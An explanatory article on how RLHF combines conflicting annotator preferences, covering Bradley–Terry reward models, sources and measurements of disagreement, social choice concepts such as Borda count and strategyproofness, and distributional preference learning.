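# Combining conflicting human feedback in RLHF: annotator disagreement, strategic misreporting and social welfare functions

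## How RLHF turns many people's comparisons into one model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output, and is best known for its use in chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it continues a prompt with text that resembles its training data. Developers want it to give useful answers, keep a decent tone and refuse some requests. Nobody knows how to write these goals as a formula, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such choices and train the model towards the kind of answer people chose.

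The annotators who supply the choices include both paid workers and ordinary users who click on one of two answers. Some prefer short answers and others long ones, and on politics, religion or risk they may want opposite things. Yet the developer ends up with one model, so the training has to settle these conflicts somehow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that studies this step using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. This step raises the practical questions of which compromise the training should aim for and whether annotators who understand the compromise will still answer honestly.

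### From a choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it can follow users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

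An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and picks the response they prefer, which may still be poor. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the researchers still reduced each rating to a binary choice before they fitted the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference.

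To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let u(x) be a person's utility for response x, a number for how good the response is for that person. The probability that the person picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = σ(β · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The factor β is choice precision, which measures how reliably a person picks the response with the higher utility. If x has a utility 0.2 higher than the other response for someone, that person picks x about 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and more than 99.9% with β = 50.

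The reward model is normally a large neural network, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number r. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the network weights under which the choices they actually observed would have been most probable. This amounts to minimising the logistic loss, a sum over all comparisons in the data:

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])).

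A comparison adds 0.69 to the sum if both responses have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest effect where the rejected response scores far above the chosen one.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, and β does not appear in it separately. If all the data came from one person who behaved as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fitted reward would approach β · u plus a constant. The comparisons alone cannot show how much of a score gap comes from precision and how much from utility, because a careful annotator with a weak preference can make the same choices as a careless annotator with a strong one.

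In the last step the developers train the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. A language model is such a rule. They do not simply chase the highest score, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it without limit drifts into responses that score well and read badly. So they keep the policy close to a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from before preference training. They choose the policy π that maximises

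E[r(q, y)] − λ · KL(π(· | q) ‖ π_ref(· | q)),

where the average runs over prompts q and over the responses y that the policy generates. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: it is the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y | q) / π_ref(y | q)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number λ sets the price of moving away. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/λ as β, which is a different quantity from choice precision.)

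This problem has an exact solution if we ignore limits on what the network can represent. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y | q) · e^(r(q, y)/λ). This shifts the reference policy towards high-scoring responses, slightly when λ is large and strongly when λ is small.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as λ · log[π(y | q) / π_ref(y | q)] plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Developers substitute this expression for r in the logistic loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

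### One reward function for many people

The Bradley–Terry formula above describes one person's choices, but the logistic loss covers everyone's comparisons without identifying who made each one, so it treats them all as coming from a single person. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect up to noise. Under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one judgment counts as an error.

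Pooling annotators' choices is reasonable when they want the same thing and occasionally make mistakes, because the mistakes average out. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well where evaluators largely agree. It becomes a problem when people disagree because they want different things. Standard RLHF, which uses one reward model for everybody and keeps no record of who made each choice, can be called pooled RLHF. The annotator's identity is then an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the training data.

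For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is short and blunt, C is long and cautious, and B is in between. Suppose also that a small population is split into two groups, and everyone within a group has the same utilities.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (majority) | 60% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| m (minority) | 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

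The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders. Members of group m also have more at stake, because their best and worst responses are 0.9 apart in utility, compared with 0.4 for members of group M. This comparison only makes sense if a unit of utility means the same for both groups. That is a substantial assumption, and several of the methods for combining preferences rely on it.

Suppose everyone has β = 10 and labels equally often. When comparing A and B, members of group M pick A 88% of the time and members of group m pick it about 2% of the time. A wins about 54% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model fitted to this pair scores A 0.14 above B. A single person with β = 10 would produce the same win rate if A were better for them by only 0.014. Pooling therefore makes two groups with strong, opposite preferences look like one nearly indifferent person, even though A is better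 by 0.2 for members of group M and B is better by 0.4 for members of group m.

The last step of training can then magnify the result. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, with equal probability. With λ = 1, the trained policy answers A about 54% of the time, which happens to match the split among the annotators. With λ = 0.05, it answers A about 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can become large in the policy. They also report that in many prominent deployments, developers remove the split on a pair even earlier, by replacing it with the majority's label and treating the rest as noise.

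### Terms from social choice theory

When annotators disagree, fitting a reward model to their comparisons is a way of making a collective decision. Three terms from social choice theory help describe such methods.

A voting rule takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, X, Y and Z, and the same ballots produce a different winner under each of three rules. The Borda count, which scores an option by how often it ranks above the others, elects Z. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects X. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and sets aside the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, elects Y.

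A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number to be maximised. For example, suppose one response gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.4. The first response is better if the function is the average utility (0.5 to 0.4), but the second is better if it is the utility of the worse-off person (0.4 to 0.1). (Textbooks often use the same term for a rule that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society, as Stanford University's *Aggregation* does.) A voting rule requires only which option each person prefers, but a social welfare function based on utilities also requires the strength of each preference, which pairwise comparisons do not record directly.

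A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, since voting for the less preferred response can only help it win. Under averaging, a participant can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people set the length of an answer by averaging the lengths they ask for. Two ask for 300 words and the third wants 500. If the third person asks for 500, the average is about 367, but if she asks for 900, it is exactly 500.

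*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists ways in which RLHF differs from an election, which may limit how far social choice theory applies to it. An election has a fixed set of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the possible responses are practically unlimited, each annotator sees only a handful, and the result is a scoring function that has to work on responses nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing in RLHF because there are so many alternatives and because the outcome is a set of scores instead of a single winner. The second reason seems weaker, because developers use the scores to decide what the model will say, and an annotator who cares about that has a motive to shift them.

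### Human comparisons beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Human comparisons no longer dominate post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, as they did when ChatGPT appeared. In the February 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance against a known solution. Where no such check exists, they can have an AI judge score responses against a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Many everyday language tasks still lack a reliable automatic check, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues,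 2026) gives this as the reason for a growing reliance on human feedback.

AI models now also make many of the comparisons, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, spending the same amount either on human comparisons, at an estimated $1.30 each, or on AI-generated and AI-labelled ones, at one to two cents each. At every matched budget up to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well on helpfulness. Human data overtook the best AI result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation it never did. However, an AI judge also did the final scoring, and a single average win rate cannot show whose preferences a model satisfies.

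Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course that AI feedback has become the default in the field, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive moat. Companies do not publish the mix of human and AI feedback they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much human data goes into the latest models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it.

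Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem of disagreement either. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. Some of that human noise is presumably people wanting different things, and a single judge gives consistent labels partly because it applies one standard, which someone has to choose. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, an AI model compares responses using a written list of principles. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who has a say in what the list contains.

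## Why annotators disagree, and how much

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and 60 choose X while 40 choose Y. Pooled RLHF treats every such split the same way and pushes X's score about 0.41 above Y's. But the annotators may disagree because they make mistakes, read the prompt differently, judge by different criteria, or want different things, and what a developer should do depends on the reason.

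### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of comparisons on which annotators disagreed, includes an algebra prompt about finding a generator of a group of integers. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics, or who is hurrying through a batch, could easily prefer it. Since there is a right answer, annotators who choose the wrong response should have no influence on the model. Majority voting works well here. If each annotator independently picks the better response 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three annotators and about 98% of the time with 101.

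Other prompts have more than one reasonable reading. When a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the program's strengths in the first person, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Annotators can prefer either response without making a mistake, and hiring more of them would only measure more exactly how many people read the prompt each way. The best response may be one that annotators weren't shown, such as asking what the user meant. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the year of Malaysia's independence as another example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A response that explains both dates seems better than one that gives whichever year most annotators preferred.

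People may also understand a prompt in the same way but judge the responses by different criteria. One user asked what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was a refusal and the other went along with the request. A hundred annotators might all agree that the second response is more helpful and the first more cautious, but still split 60–40 because 60 of them put helpfulness first. The developer can ask for separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness and then decide how much each should count. If annotators give only an overall choice, the balance depends on how many of them favour each criterion, and each annotator's criterion is a form of hidden context.

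Disagreement is hardest to handle when people want or need different things. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another person would find the same words intrusive. The example population has this kind of conflict too. If its members compare A with C at β = 50, practically everyone in group M picks A and everyone in group m picks C, which gives a 60–40 split that does not reflect group m's higher stakes. Nobody has made a mistake or misread the prompt, and separate ratings would not remove the conflict. The developer can look for a compromise such as B, give different users different responses, or choose a rule for deciding whose preference prevails.

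Vote counts alone cannot show which of these has happened, but one way to find out is to let annotators discuss their choices. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the researchers who built a well-known dataset of summary comparisons agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that most of their disagreement came from oversights or from different readings of the task. But colleagues on one project probably share an idea of what makes a good summary, and people sometimes give way in a discussion without changing their minds. Discussion would probably not produce the same level of agreement on prompts about religion.

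An even split can also mean that the responses are similar in quality. In the same dataset, 22 people split 11–11 between two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. In both summaries, the question was whether the writer should revisit childhood places or see new ones. The vote on another pair was 22–0. But an 11–11 vote could equally come from two groups with strong, opposite preferences, like the near-even vote on A and B in the example population.

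### What annotators are there to contribute

How a developer should treat disagreement also depends on why they consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at, so an annotator who disagrees with them is wrong, and they can overrule her. OpenAI came close to this with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators.

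When annotators serve as a source of evidence, they help developers find out something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's view, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Developers should look for expertise when they want to establish a fact, while the usual way to learn a community's views is to ask a representative sample, as in an opinion poll.

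When annotators have authority, their choices count because of who they are, whether or not the choices are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. He thinks it needs to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer probably has to consent to its authority. An ordinary pool of crowdworkers meets neither condition.

The standard for judging a method of combining answers depends on which of these roles the annotators have. Under extension, a good method recovers what the designers would have said, and under evidence, it recovers the fact or the actual distribution of opinion. Methods for both roles can be judged by accuracy, because the correct result exists independently of the votes. Under authority, there is no such result because the annotators are making the decision rather than estimating something, so the method has to be fair to the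 people who lose.

Coyne also allows weighting by group when annotators' judgments are treated as evidence. If a group makes up 40% of a community but only 20% of its annotators, a developer who wants to know what the community thinks should give each of those annotators more weight. This makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't settle what the model should do if opinion is divided. Fairness can also matter in choosing whom to ask, since leaving a group out of a poll about community standards may wrong its members even if the estimate hardly changes.

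When a user asks for the correct dose of a drug and two responses give different doses, Coyne treats the choice between them as a matter of evidence. If 60 untrained annotators choose one dose and 40 pharmacists choose the other, the developer should follow the pharmacists. The 60 have no grounds to complain that a smaller group overruled them, because nobody has a right to have their guess about a dose respected.

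Coyne's political example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He assigns this choice to authority, even though there is a fact about who won, because he thinks refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is debatable, since many people would object to a vote that let a model withhold a well-established fact. Still, the example shows how the two roles differ. Expertise in elections makes someone a better judge of who won, but it doesn't obviously give them a greater say in which subjects a widely used model will discuss.

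If 60 members of a representative panel want the model to answer and 40 want it to decline, majority rule is the natural starting point. Coyne notes that majority rule is appealing partly because people vote on many different issues, so those who lose one vote can expect to win another. A minority that loses every vote does not get this benefit. Group m would be such a minority if the two groups split over every prompt as they do over A and C.

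Developers can easily mix these roles by accident. If they remove annotators who disagree with their staff, for example, they can't then claim that the rest represent the public. Coyne worries that such claims let a company appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour while it keeps control. He also suspects that vague instructions cause some disagreement. When annotators are told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply what she thinks is company policy, another his own view, and a third the community's standards.

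### How much people disagree

Annotators often disagree, even about everyday requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, mostly to prompts from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair contested if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides for 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

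The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and assigned each pair one or more of ten causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The researchers were inferring other people's reasons, and they agreed with one another only moderately about the causes. But even if they missed half of the errors, mistakes would still not explain most of the disagreement. Much of it is about length and layout, and being outvoted on those does people little harm.

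Some apparent disagreement comes from making people choose between responses. Chua and colleagues instead asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, so they could accept all of them or none. Three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. The response in one of the three positions won for only 14 prompts but was acceptable to a majority for 73, so a method that keeps only the winner would discard it in most of those 73 cases.

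The 79% figure doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that the prompts had several culturally valid answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The result does show that "Which response is best?" and "Which responses are acceptable?" are different questions, and that people who disagree on the first may agree on the second.

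The largest study of deeper differences in values is *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which includes a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an existing model's default answer. The values came from two dimensions that researchers often use to compare societies: secular versus traditional, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four combinations of values.

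The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range the models covered. Annotators usually choose among responses that such models write, so comparison data can understate how much people differ. When the researchers generated four responses to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average. A religious and a secular annotator may then pick the same response because the one the religious annotator would have preferred was not among the four.

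To fix this, they asked one model for four responses at once and told it that the responses should represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. In an experiment that used an AI judge in place of human annotators, models fine-tuned on the usual responses hardly moved towards the target values, with win rates near 50% against the original model. With the more varied responses, win rates reached about 70–90%. The judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the method can teach a model a given value, but not that people who hold that value would be satisfied.

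Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. This overlap lets researchers see how opinion divides on a particular choice and estimate how well a single response would serve different people. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, which may help separate mistakes from real differences.

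An earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), instead recorded detailed information about each annotator. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with language models, many about values or controversial subjects, and scored 68,371 responses. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and values and wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI model to behave, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training. Researchers can link each score to this profile. However, participants mostly wrote their own prompts, and only one person judged the responses to each. PRISM can therefore show what kinds of people like what kinds of responses, but it cannot directly show two people disagreeing about the same pair of responses.

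*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether disagreement follows demographic lines. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. Raters gave the same response different scores in 85.3% of cases, but this figure includes differences as small as one point on a five-point scale.

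Some of the variation was between groups. In a regression controlling for country, age and other characteristics, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives as 27% more so than liberals. But members of the same group disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within these groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An annotator's gender or politics is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular response.

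### What training does with a contested pair

A reward model can give two responses quite different scores even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained one reward model to predict the usual rating of each response in HelpSteer2. Its average score gap between two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. On contested pairs the gap was 1.22, roughly halfway between the two. It rose to 1.34 on contested pairs where annotators had strong preferences on both sides.

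The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could serve as a warning that a pair is contested. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more doubtful than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary reward models they tested, including two large ones from other developers, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made little difference. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did somewhat better, with similar accuracy at predicting which response people preferred, but even the best versions were still poor at detecting contested pairs, scoring 0.58 to 0.65.

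An AI judge's verdicts don't show which pairs people disagree on either. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators had split over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. Developers who replace human annotators with such a judge would get a consistent policy on refusals that nobody chose.

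It also matters what developers do with disagreement before training starts. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models on toxicity ratings and handled conflicting ratings in five ways. They then compared the toxicity of each model's output with that of the same model before training:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
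| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Part of this difference may come from the amount of data. Raters agreed completely on only about one response in seven, so the last method, which keeps only those responses, leaves much less to learn from. But averaging also reduces several ratings to one per response, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging probably did well because it preserves some information about a dissenting minority, which a majority vote discards. The choice of method also affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping all ratings instead of the majority's lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, while using women's ratings instead of men's lowered it by 0.035.

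The toxicity scores in these results came from an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, although they agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. More importantly, people disagree about what is toxic, so a less toxic model does not necessarily satisfy more people. Still, Gooding and Mansoor report a similar pattern for summaries. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a natural mix of agreed and contested pairs was the most accurate on new comparisons, ahead of the one trained only on the pairs with the most agreement. The model trained only on the most contested pairs did worst.

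### How far annotators differ from users

All of this depends on whose disagreements get into the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare their dataset with PRISM and with HH, the comparisons that Anthropic published from its early work on helpful and harmless assistants:

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons not in English | Annotators in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
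| HH | 115 | 0% | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 1% | 473 (United States and United Kingdom) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 66% | 2,215 (five countries) |

Public datasets have become broader, but even the newest covers only five countries, and its annotators came through a data-labelling company. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities. None of these projects compares its annotators with the users of a commercial chatbot, and developers disclose little about the people who label their private data, so we cannot say how much annotators differ from users for any leading model. The finding that 21 models matched the values of only 41% of survey participants gives some idea of how far models are from the public, but the choice of annotators may be only one cause, since the text that models learn from before RLHF probably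 matters too.

Even a modest gap between a group's share of the labels and its share of the population can change which answer the trained model favours. In the example population, A narrowly beat B when each group labelled in proportion to its size. If group m supplied half of the labels instead of 40%, and nobody's preferences changed, A would win only about 45% of the comparisons at the same β of 10. With λ = 0.05, the trained model would then answer A about 2% of the time instead of 95%.

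A representative pool prevents this kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee that a model represents each group correctly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model asked to imitate each group could predict 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction would still match the population's true figure of 50%, so a developer would notice the error only by checking each group separately.

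## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Even if a pool of annotators matches the population exactly, their comparisons still conflict, and the reward model has to give each response a single score. The developer usually doesn't specify how to weigh one person's preference against another's, so the logistic loss determines the weighting. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with this loss ranks responses by Borda count, the average rate at which each response wins against the others.

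### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, samples every pair of responses equally often, and uses a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Annotators may disagree for any reason, because the proof uses only the pooled win rates. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins.

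The loss is at its minimum when no small change to any score would reduce it. Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives one equation for each response x:

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y), where both sums run over every other response y.

The left-hand side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for x, and the right-hand side is the number x would get, on average, if it were compared once with each of the other responses. So the fitted scores predict every response's total correctly, although their predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

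Counting a comparison of x with itself, which x wins half the time, adds ½ to both sides. The left-hand side becomes S(r(x)), where S(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y)) and the sum runs over all responses y, including x. S is the same function for every response and increases with t, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Dividing the wins by the number of rivals gives the Borda count, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the responses in the same order.

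Sometimes the loss has no minimum, for example when one response wins every comparison and its score can increase without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

### How careful annotators can change the winner

The table gives the example population's pooled win rates and Borda counts at three levels of choice precision, with everyone's utilities unchanged.

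| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins against B | 0.490 | 0.486 | 0.536 |
| A wins against C | 0.475 | 0.533 | 0.589 |
| B wins against C | 0.481 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Borda count of A | 0.483 | 0.510 | 0.562 |
| Borda count of B | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.498 |
| Borda count of C | 0.522 | 0.499 | 0.440 |
| Order of the fitted scores | C, B, A | A, C, B | A, B, C |

At β = 1, the reward model ranks C first and A last, which matches the order of their average utilities (0.58 for C, 0.50 for B and 0.46 for A). At β = 10, the order reverses and matches the preferences of group M, the 60% majority. A replaces C in first place at a β of about 4.6.

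This happens because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small values of t, where σ(t) is close to ½ + t/4. If every utility difference is small once multiplied by β, the pooled win rate of x over y is close to ½ plus β/4 times the difference in their average utilities. For A against C at β = 1, this gives ½ + ¼ × (0.46 − 0.58) = 0.47, almost exactly the figure in the table. Members of group M prefer A by 0.4 and pick it 60% of the time, while members of group m prefer C by 0.9 and pick it 71% of the time. Group m has more at stake, so its members make fewer mistakes, which gives their preference extra weight.

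The curve is flat for large differences. At β = 10, members of group M pick A over C 98% of the time, and members of group m pick C more than 99.9% of the time. Group m still cares more than twice as much, but this no longer shows in the votes because both groups almost always choose their favourite. A's win rate is therefore close to 0.6, the share of people who prefer it.

Developers usually want careful annotation, which raises β. But when people want different things, more careful choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. In this population, more careful annotation moves the model from the response with the highest average utility to the one with the lowest.

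Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of the harm this could do. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the assistant for the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college. However, the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Ignoring intensity gives some protection against a small group with very strong views.

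### What the comparisons leave out

A different loss function would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if annotators always pick the response they prefer, no deterministic method can recover the order of average utilities in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. For example, suppose group m's utilities for A, B and C were 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 instead of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Its members would make the same choices, so the data would be identical and a deterministic method would return the same order. But the average utilities would now be 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C, which reverses the correct order.

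Pooled training does rank responses by average utility if, for example, people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and some of the differences between these deviations are close to zero. This assumption may be reasonable when the deviations are random mistakes, but it is less plausible when they reflect lasting differences between people. In the example population, everyone who gets more than the average utility from A gets less than the average from C, so the deviations are not independent.

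The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose β is 50, so that practically everyone picks their favourite, and the developer adds two versions of C that each give everyone 0.1 less utility. Before the addition, the Borda counts are 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for C. Afterwards, A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other responses. But C wins about 99% of its comparisons with the two inferior versions, which raises its Borda count to about 0.70 and puts it in first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

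In RLHF, the responses usually come from the model in training, which produces some kinds of answer much more often than others. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the earlier proof still works, but each rival is weighted by how often it appears. A response then scores well if annotators tend to prefer it to what the model usually writes. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that training data can become unbalanced through accidental repetition or deliberate manipulation. They propose that adding near-duplicates of a response should not significantly change the learned rewards.

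Because of the theorem, researchers now often discuss reward models as if they were voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), for instance, describes RLHF as implementing a voting rule even when its designers intend to stay neutral. One of the Borda count's well-studied weaknesses is that it can reward voters for misreporting their preferences.

### Learning a spread of scores

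Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. The reward model learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution should be narrow for a response that everyone finds mediocre and wide for one that some people love and others hate.

In the simpler of their two versions, the model gives each response x a mean score m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). It treats a comparison as two independent draws, one from each response's distribution, and predicts that the higher draw wins. The probability that x beats y is then

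Φ([m(x) − m(y)] / √[s(x)² + s(y)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the observed choices most probable. The second version, called categorical, gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels, so the distribution can take other shapes.

A single pair of responses provides little evidence about the spread. If x beats y 60% of the time, there could be a small gap between narrow distributions or a large gap between wide ones. Comparing x with many other responses provides more evidence. If x wins about 60% of the time against both good and poor responses, a wide distribution fits best, because it makes the quality of the other response matter less.

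The researchers summarise the effect of hidden context with r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. The rest comes from the spread within each response's distribution of scores. A value near 1 suggests that the score depends almost entirely on the response, while a low value suggests that the data omit something that affects the score.

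They tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset. For half of the pairs, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half, the more harmless one. Combining the halves without recording which criterion applied made the criterion hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The corresponding values for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

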